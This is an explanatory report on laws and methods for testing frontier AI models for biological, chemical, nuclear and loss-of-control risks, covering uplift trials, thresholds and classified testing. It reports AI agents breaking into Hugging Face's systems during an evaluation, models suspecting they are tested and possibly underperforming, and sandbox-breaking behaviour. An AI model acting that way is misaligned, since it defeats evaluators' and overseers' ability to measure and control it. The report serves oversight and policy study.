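# Requiring frontier AI developers to test for CBRN and existential risks in secure environments

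## What a testing requirement would ask of developers

Several laws and bills would require developers of the most capable AI models to test whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and whether it could escape human control. Some proposals would also require developers to test in secure conditions, and some would forbid release until testing is finished. These general-purpose models can write software, explain chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, so nobody can tell from their intended use what harm they could do.

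A frontier model is a general-purpose model near the top of current capability. Many laws define the category more precisely by the amount of computation used in training, because a developer knows that number before anyone has tested the model. A common threshold in US texts is $10^{26}$ operations, where an operation is one arithmetic step. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, which explains a House bill of July 2026, the count includes the original training run and any substantial later modification. But computation is only a rough proxy for danger, because a small model with the right training data may contain more knowledge about viruses than a large one. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) addressed part of this problem by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, at $10^{23}$ operations, for models trained mainly on biological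 sequence data.

A model could give someone trying to build a weapon the help they would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that give instructions for obtaining pathogens and toxins, simplify procedures and troubleshoot laboratory errors. In one study it cites, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Some experts argue that a novice would still have to acquire equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. The size of the added risk remains uncertain.

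Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user and that people cannot readily stop or correct it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that take actions on computers by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation by OpenAI. In the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions had coincided in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel's default explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. Because the agents were being tested at the time, the incident also made the safety of testing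 conditions a concern.

For the most part, the developer alone judges whether its tests are good enough. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against weapons queries. Bengio and colleagues recount that Anthropic's tests had not definitively shown that its Claude Opus 4 model had reached the company's own danger level for CBRN help. Anthropic added the protections because it could not rule out that further tests would show this. The decision was Anthropic's to make, and a less cautious company could have taken the same results as grounds to release the model without the protections.

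Developers' written safety policies leave much open to interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most of the policies used phrases like "may consider" for large steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision. The scores measure written commitments, so a low score does not show that a company tests badly, but it does mean that outsiders have little to hold the company to.

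The main political dispute is whether to accept this arrangement. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has sponsored a bill for mandatory government reviews, argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's part (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that AI firms should police themselves (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

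### Four duties that go under one name

People use "mandatory testing" for four different duties, and a law can impose some of them without the rest.

1. Write a testing framework. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which risks it will look for, how it will test for them and what it will do about the results. Its central part is the threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the developer must act. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds in if-then pairs: if a measure of danger reaches one level, then a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level, and a developer that cannot get its safeguards that far should pause.
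2. Run the tests. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of what it tends to do. Red-teaming is the adversarial kind, in which experts try to get harmful help or behaviour out of the model. Much depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting the model's best performance. A lazy test satisfies a loosely worded duty as well as a thorough one does.
3. Run them in secure conditions. That takes computers, premises, staff and rules that keep a dangerous test from harming anyone outside and from leaking either the model or hazardous information. The need is greater than it may look. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, frequently receives versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing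 With Google DeepMind*. Testers want such versions because a model that refuses every question reveals little about what it knows. The model in the test room can therefore be more dangerous than the one on sale.
4. Hold back release. A release condition bars a developer from offering a model to others until a stated step is complete or a stated result is in. A rule that the tests be finished only delays a dangerous model. A rule that the model pass them can stop it, but then somebody has to decide what counts as a pass.

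Without the release condition, a developer could write a framework, test its model securely and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a company called Northgate writes a framework with a threshold: if a model raises novices' success rate on a harmless stand-in for a weapons task by 20 percentage points, Northgate will add safeguards and "may consider" delaying release. It recruits 80 volunteers with no laboratory training and gives 40 of them the model and the internet, and the other 40 the internet alone. The trial takes place in an offline building with vetted staff, and nothing leaks. With the model, 26 of 40 succeed, compared with 10 of 40 without it, a gap of 40 percentage points, or twice the threshold. Northgate's managers consider a delay, but a rival is launching the following week, so they release the model on schedule with a filter that a determined user can get around.

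Actual proposals differ in how much of this list they would require. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have developers write and publish a framework, summarize their tests and certify their own compliance, with no outside approval before release. At the other end, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing and bar deployment unless they comply, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

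Bills, codes and voluntary commitments on frontier AI overlap most on the milder duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine of them up to June 2026. All nine include four obligations: a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk, and publication of the framework. All but Anthropic's proposal also include security measures, mostly to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, but protecting them is only part of running a dangerous test safely. The nine texts differ on whether outsiders must do any of the evaluating, and legislators in both California and New York added such a requirement and then removed it.

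### Uplift and its baseline

Northgate's trial measured uplift: the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have the model, compared with the same person without it. What the person can achieve without the model is the baseline. As a formula,

$$U = P(\text{success with model}) - P(\text{success without model})$$

In Northgate's case $U = 26/40 - 10/40 = 0.65 - 0.25 = 0.40$, or 40 percentage points. (One person cannot attempt the task for the first time twice, which is why the trial compares two similar groups.)

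Subtracting the internet-only success rate excludes what people could do without the model. If 26 of 40 volunteers had also succeeded with the internet alone, the model would have looked just as capable, but its uplift would have been zero. The FRONTIER Act in effect sets a similar legal baseline. As the Office of Rep. Trahan summarizes it, the Act counts a model's help with a weapon only where that help is "not otherwise publicly available".

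Measured uplift depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If Northgate had given its comparison group only textbooks, and 4 of 40 had succeeded, uplift for the same model would have been 0.55. If the comparison group had used last year's AI model, and 22 of 40 had succeeded, uplift would have been 0.10, which is under the threshold, and Northgate would have had no duty to act. A developer that compares each new model only with the previous one can report a small uplift every time, even as the total grows. Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in real policies. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

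Measuring uplift as a difference in success rates can also hide a large proportional increase. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 6% has an uplift of only 0.05, yet it makes success six times as likely. If the task is releasing a contagious pathogen, that sixfold increase may be the more frightening result. A sensible threshold would consider the difference, the ratio and the harm at stake. The formula can't be applied directly to loss of control, because the danger there is what a model does by itself, and there is no human attempt to compare it with.

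### Catastrophic and existential risk

These laws and the arguments for them concern two kinds of risk, catastrophic and existential. Catastrophic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, which US bills define with numerical thresholds. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a CBRN or cyber weapon, certain crimes or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model's evasion of control. CSIS found that other US bills set the threshold between 50 and 100 deaths. The EU's definition also includes infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a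 permanent and unrecoverable loss of human control over the future.

The numerical threshold makes a law workable. A developer can test whether a model would help a novice make enough of a toxin to kill 50 people, and specialists can check the result against what they know of past attacks. After an incident, a court can count the deaths and add up the damage. The threshold also keeps everyday harms, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice to one patient, out of a statute about disasters. These advantages don't extend to extinction, which has no past cases for comparison and would leave no court to assess the harm. Experts also disagree widely about its probability.

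These statutes legally cover extinction because it would exceed their threshold of 50 deaths, but the threshold does not measure extinction risk. Extinction would kill roughly eight billion people, about 160 million times the threshold, so models that exceed it can differ enormously in how much harm they could help cause. A nerve agent that kills 60 people in a railway station cannot spread to the next city, while an engineered pathogen might, yet helping with either puts a model over the threshold. A passing result gives some reassurance about weapons, because a model that cannot help kill 50 people is very unlikely to be able to help kill everyone. A failing result shows that a model exceeds the threshold, but not by how much.

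A threshold based on deaths or damage fits loss of control less well. Loss of control could become permanent without any single incident that kills 50 people, for instance if AI systems gradually took over work that people could no longer take back. The FRONTIER Act lists evasion of control, but as a way that the deaths or damage could come about. Its separate duty to report safety incidents covers loss of control in its own right, so an official might at least hear of the early signs.

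### From company policies to government testing

Developers wrote the early frameworks themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both tied safeguards to a model's test results. CSIS notes that OpenAI also openly argued for government licensing of powerful models in 2023. Leading companies signed joint safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve of them had published frameworks by late 2025.

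The US government's first binding step was President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to make developers report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-teaming. The order lists lowering the barrier to CBRN weapons and evading human control among the dangers. It was weak as a testing requirement. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report results only from relevant tests it had conducted, so a company that had run none had no results to report. The reporting duty also did not require companies to delay release. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and turned federal policy toward removing obstacles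 to AI development.

The US government moved back toward testing in 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, described a process under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". In May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change of approach. The executive order that followed in June was milder than the process Hassett had described. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial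 Intelligence* (2026), it asked companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners got it, and it selected models by their cyber capabilities, so skill in biology alone would not bring a model under the order. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration then kept its framework private, which annoyed smaller developers.

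As of December 2026, EU law goes furthest, requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish frameworks. Illinois also requires them to hire outside auditors, but the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until the start of 2027. US federal testing is voluntary. Six companies that signed an accord with President Trump in September agreed on December 3 to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these regimes requires developers to wait for an outside body's verdict before release. Gottheimer's bill generally would, and it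 has gone to two House committees.

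## Measuring whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons

To learn anything from a trial like Northgate's, a developer has to describe the threat, choose tests that fit the hardest step, get the model's best performance, compare that with what people could do without the model, and decide how much extra help is too much. The tests that researchers and companies published in 2026 differ on nearly all of these points, which largely explains why their results seem to conflict.

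### Who the attacker is, and where they would get stuck

A model that is no use to a state laboratory could greatly help a student with a few thousand dollars. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) argues that developers often describe the attacker only vaguely, so nobody can compare their results. Zhang wants testers to write down six attributes of the attacker before they start: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time.

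Anthropic defines each of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons with a particular kind of attacker in mind. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model in September, describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. A CB-2 model could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Testing therefore requires novices for CB-1 and specialists for CB-2. Real misuse may not fit either description neatly. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Most trials recruit people with far less training than a working scientist.

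An attacker has to choose an agent, get materials, produce the agent, turn it into a weapon, deliver it and avoid arrest. If these steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances at each step, so help with the hardest step can raise the overall chance the most. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of writing a workable plan and a 4% chance of carrying out the laboratory work. The chance of doing both is 2%. A model that guarantees a workable plan raises that to 4%, while one that raises the chance of completing the laboratory work to 40% raises it to 20%. A developer that tests only planning would rank the first model as more dangerous, even though the second helps the novice more.

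For novices, the hardest step may be hands-on lab work, such as keeping cells alive and uncontaminated and noticing when a culture looks wrong. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, because people learn it by watching and practising and seldom write it down. For a well-funded team trying to make something new, the hardest part may be scientific judgement. In both cases, testers measure a harmless stand-in because they can't let volunteers make a real weapon.

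### Benchmarks and expert red-teaming

A question benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. LAB-Bench covers practical biology research skills, such as understanding protocols. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many about what has gone wrong in an experiment, and o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts on it. Anthropic has used the test as evidence on CB-1, including in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, lists scores between 0.40 and 0.57 out of 1. LAB-Bench seems to have become less prominent. The Mythos 5.1 card uses other life-science benchmarks instead, such as BioMysteryBench and ProteinGym Hard.

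Benchmarks are cheap, and a developer can rerun them on every version of a model. But specialists write the questions, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a novice may not know what to ask, may miss an error in the answer and may not know how to follow up. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that an untrained person could extract and use it. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview had already reached the ceiling on many of Anthropic's concrete tests, so those tests cannot show whether the next model is more dangerous.

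Some newer benchmarks test whether a model can do the work itself. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three tasks that require both biology and software skills: writing code for laboratory robots that handle liquids, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and getting past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Every agent they tested beat the median expert on all three, though the agents did less well where a task required new reasoning in bioinformatics. In three laboratory experiments, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high ran on a robot and assembled DNA with the expected sequence. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because a robot can follow a script without a person skilled in the manual work. However, a user would still need access to a robot, and Liu and colleagues tested only some of the steps a weapon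 would require.

Expert red-teamers spend hours or days with a model and grade the help they get from it. They can follow up interesting answers and notice good ideas that no benchmark covers. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teaming is valuable for proving that a dangerous capability exists. But without a comparison group, they argue, it isn't by itself a stable basis for deciding whether a model systematically helps non-experts. Red-teaming suits CB-2 better than CB-1 because so few people have the expertise a CB-2 model would replace that nobody could recruit hundreds of them for a trial.

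### Getting the model's best performance

Each of these methods can underestimate what a model can do if testers use it poorly. Testers usually start by removing the model's refusals. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, and Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, switched off. Testers can then add tools, better prompts, more computing time and further training.

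There is disagreement about how much time and computing a model should get in these tests. In one of Anthropic's tests for CB-2, Mythos 5.1 had to model and design RNA sequences with up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Human participants had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* puts the price of a million tokens at $50 and the pay of a suitable scientist at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimates that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. A serious attacker would presumably spend more than $50. If the model's score was still rising when the tokens ran out, the test understated the model's ability.

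Models may also detect that they are being tested. Anthropic found that output from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, included suspicions of being tested more often than output from any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a weapons test, a model might perform below its ability, and its low score would look the same as that of a model that can't do the task.

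### The largest laboratory trial

A controlled trial measures uplift directly, while the other methods provide only indirect evidence of it. Hong and colleagues ran the largest one so far in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models.

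The participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. Staff trained them in safety and gave them goals, but no protocols. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The model arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They could also use GPT-5 once it came out, about two weeks before the sessions ended. Firewalls blocked the internet arm from using AI tools.

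Together, the five tasks used non-pathogenic materials to model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured a quantity of RNA. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which study arm they came from.

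Four of the 77 people with models met that standard (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, and a one-sided test gave $P = 0.759$. The trial therefore found no significant benefit, but the interval is so wide that models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

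The secondary results lean slightly toward a benefit. The model arm had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without ($P = 0.059$), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who kept up their attendance, the cell culture gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% ($P = 0.025$). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, so a single result at that level isn't strong evidence. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

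After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 85% that the effect was positive. I think the trial suggests a modest benefit but does not establish one.

The models helped less than might have been expected from their ability to beat experts on written tests, partly because of how people used them. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the model arm never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. For the DNA task, the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents. Both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

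Hong and colleagues left obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory out of their trial, and they caution against reading the result as a worst-case estimate. The result may also be out of date, because the trial tested models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced several times by December 2026.

### What "no significant difference" can mean

The trial was too small, given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm to complete the core tasks, but only about one participant in 17 did overall.

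Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each arm:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the success rate without the model and $p_2$ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Suppose a model doubles novices' success from 5% to 10%. Then

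$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

With 76 people per arm, the power to detect that doubling is only about 22%. Nearly four trials in five would miss it.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per arm for 80% power | Power with 76 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,468 | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 22% |
| 5% | 15% | 138 | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 73 | 82% |

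Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. This lowers the number of participants needed to detect a doubling to about 340 per arm and raises the power with 76 people per arm to about 32%. They calculated a similar figure from the success rate in the internet arm, roughly 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

"No significant difference" can therefore mean that a model gives no help, that it doubles an attacker's chances but the trial was too small to detect this, that the help comes at a step the trial left out, or that the volunteers used the model poorly. The confidence interval at least shows how large an effect the data still allow. A developer that wants to claim uplift below some threshold should show that the top of the interval is below it. The interval for Hong and colleagues' main result did not exclude a doubling.

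Larger trials would make it easier to detect a difference between groups, but two arms of 430 people, with each person attending for 156 hours, would take about 134,000 hours of participants' time. Trials this large would also be hard to repeat for each new model, since Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026 alone. Scoring intermediate steps lets a smaller trial detect a difference, because more people make partial progress than finish.

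### Trials on computers and on paper

Models help novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so an attacker who let the model do more might gain more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, despite the safeguards.

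The two results are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, takes them as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern ($P = 0.27$), but their test was weak because they could run it only for cell culture and nearly all their participants had little experience.

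Developers' own trials have mostly been small. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Gupta and colleagues list scores of 2.53 times the control group's with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. In groups this small, one unusually good or bad participant can change the ratio substantially.

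In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection described a test in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. Reflection checked the plans for 14 elements that a laboratory protocol would need. The sample was small and had a large outlier, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The comparison can't support that conclusion because it measured Beam only against another model, and both could still help novices much more than a search engine would.

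Chemical weapons have had far less attention than biological ones. Of the ten earlier human studies in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, nine dealt wholly or mainly with biology, and the other, a 2024 Anthropic trial involving 30 experts, covered all the CBRN fields together. Chemical red-teaming has also been limited, with two experts doing it for Mythos Preview (*Section 2*). Biology results are a poor substitute for chemical testing because a model's usefulness varies a good deal between fields, as Amazon found when it compared them.

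### Fixing the threshold in advance

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published their Threshold Exceedance Criteria in July 2026. They wanted to settle what would count as uplift before anyone collected data, and they sorted the criteria into three groups.

To count as a non-expert in chemistry or biology, a participant must have taken at least one college-level course in the subject but not finished a degree in it. Gupta and colleagues reason that someone with no science training couldn't act on a model's instructions, while someone with more training could do harm without the model. These criteria keep the question clear but exclude the kind of working scientist Anthropic blocked in September.

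The threat criteria require testers to state which steps of the attack they cover, from acquiring materials to evading defences, and to use a scenario in which the attacker aims to cause 100 or more casualties. In Amazon's study, the chemical and biological scenarios both featured a lone attacker with $7,500.

The central capability criterion is material uplift over public tools. Experts score each step of a plan without knowing whether a model helped. An improvement counts only if it is statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and amounts to at least 10% of the scoring scale. It must also appear both when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to revise a plan they already have. Three supporting criteria cover whether the model teaches at an expert's level, whether it gives usable technical instructions, and whether the finished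 plans look reliable enough to work. Gupta and colleagues declare uplift overall only if a model exceeds every capability criterion.

The study had 527 participants and 67 expert graders across the four CBRN fields. Some participants planned with only a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Others never used the model, and the rest had it from the start. The chemical and biological parts each had 45 to 49 people per group. Only the radiological part showed material uplift; the chemical and biological parts did not. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the criteria.

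The chemical and biological results were quite different. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones. In chemistry, the model also improved the practical, non-scientific parts of existing plans, but not the science. Graders gave model-assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, which Gupta and colleagues compared with the roughly 3% of past chemical plots that had done so. That gap is hard to interpret because graders may overestimate how likely a written plan is to succeed in practice.

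The test of revision is flawed because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. Any improvement therefore combines the model's help with the effect of four more hours of work, which would tend to exaggerate uplift. The decision rule tends to understate uplift, because a finding of uplift requires every one of several conditions to be met, and groups of about 45 are too small to detect modest effects. Since nobody carried out the plans, the scores are experts' guesses. But outsiders can check how the framework's rule was applied, see which number would have changed the result, and dispute it.

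### How Anthropic made the call in 2026

The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on judging overall risk, according to *Section 2*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. This is partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 despite its CB-1 capabilities, with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

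The next decision, in November, concerned a stronger model that Anthropic sells in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Help Net Security reports that Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, which an older model answers instead.

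Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 came largely from teams of specialists who used Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult stand-in problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings. In one scenario, which involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which was released seven weeks earlier. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

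Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. Each model does a little better than the last, and without a threshold stated beforehand, each small improvement can look acceptable. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

The outside review of Mythos 5.1 reached a similar position two models earlier. It agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but found that this judgement depended heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, with just three for chemical weapons. Its main concern was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although the company had arranged outside reviews for other dangers. Three outside bodies, including UK AISI, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Help Net Security mentions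 these bodies in connection with unsafe behaviour, so their tests may not address the complaint about biology.

The CB-2 threshold also changed during the year. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, says that CB-2 once concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. In June, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, but called that judgement much less clear than before. Under the older wording, as ConductAtlas reports it, Mythos 5 might have met the threshold.

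In February, according to James Zhang, Anthropic warned that it might soon become difficult or impossible to clearly rule out that a model had crossed the next threshold. Similar doubt about Claude Opus 4 had led the company to add protections in 2025. For Mythos 5.1, it held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty", but treated the threshold as not crossed and kept its existing safeguards.

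## Testing nuclear and radiological knowledge when the answers are secret

Outsiders could dispute Anthropic's decisions on biology because the company had published many of its tests and scores, but they can't do the same for nuclear weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law. A developer may therefore not be allowed to hold the test questions, know the right answers or learn why its model failed. The US government can run the test itself, but then almost nobody else can check the result.

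### Restricted Data

Most US nuclear weapons secrets belong to a legal category called Restricted Data. It dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the Department of Energy's *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information*. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception, according to the guide *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

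Restricted Data is classified "when originated or by operation of the law", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricted data*, so no official has to decide to classify it, as one usually does for other government secrets. A physicist who worked out a weapon design at home could therefore create classified information without seeing a secret document. The Department of Energy's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), apply to anyone who might generate such information. Only the department can declassify it, and documents that contain it don't become public automatically with age, according to a Department of Energy (2010) overview.

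A developer can ask its own model a hard question about weapon design, but its staff may not be able to tell whether the answer is right. If it is right, the company may now have Restricted Data on an ordinary server. Officials wrote the rules on Restricted Data with people in mind, so it is less clear how they apply to text that a model produces. The department issues permits for private access to Restricted Data, but FindLaw's copy of the regulations limits them to data on civil uses of atomic energy, so the company can't simply apply for the answers.

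A developer doesn't need secret information to test whether its model refuses questions about building a bomb. This test is worth doing, but it doesn't show what the model could tell someone who got past the refusals.

### How a classified test works

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October 2024, President Biden told the department and other agencies to carry out AI safety tests in classified settings.

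A test of this kind has four steps.

1. Bring in the model. Testers can't type a classified question into a public chatbot, because the question would travel to the company's servers. They need a copy of the model inside a classified system, or a connection that never leaves one. NNSA used a Top Secret cloud run by Amazon Web Services, on servers that the department already had, according to *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article.
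2. Question it. Experts with security clearances try to get useful weapons information out of the model and follow up on promising answers.
3. Score the answers. The experts compare them with what they know about real weapons. The questions, answers and detailed scores all stay inside.
4. Send back a summary. Before it leaves, someone has to check that the summary doesn't itself reveal a secret.

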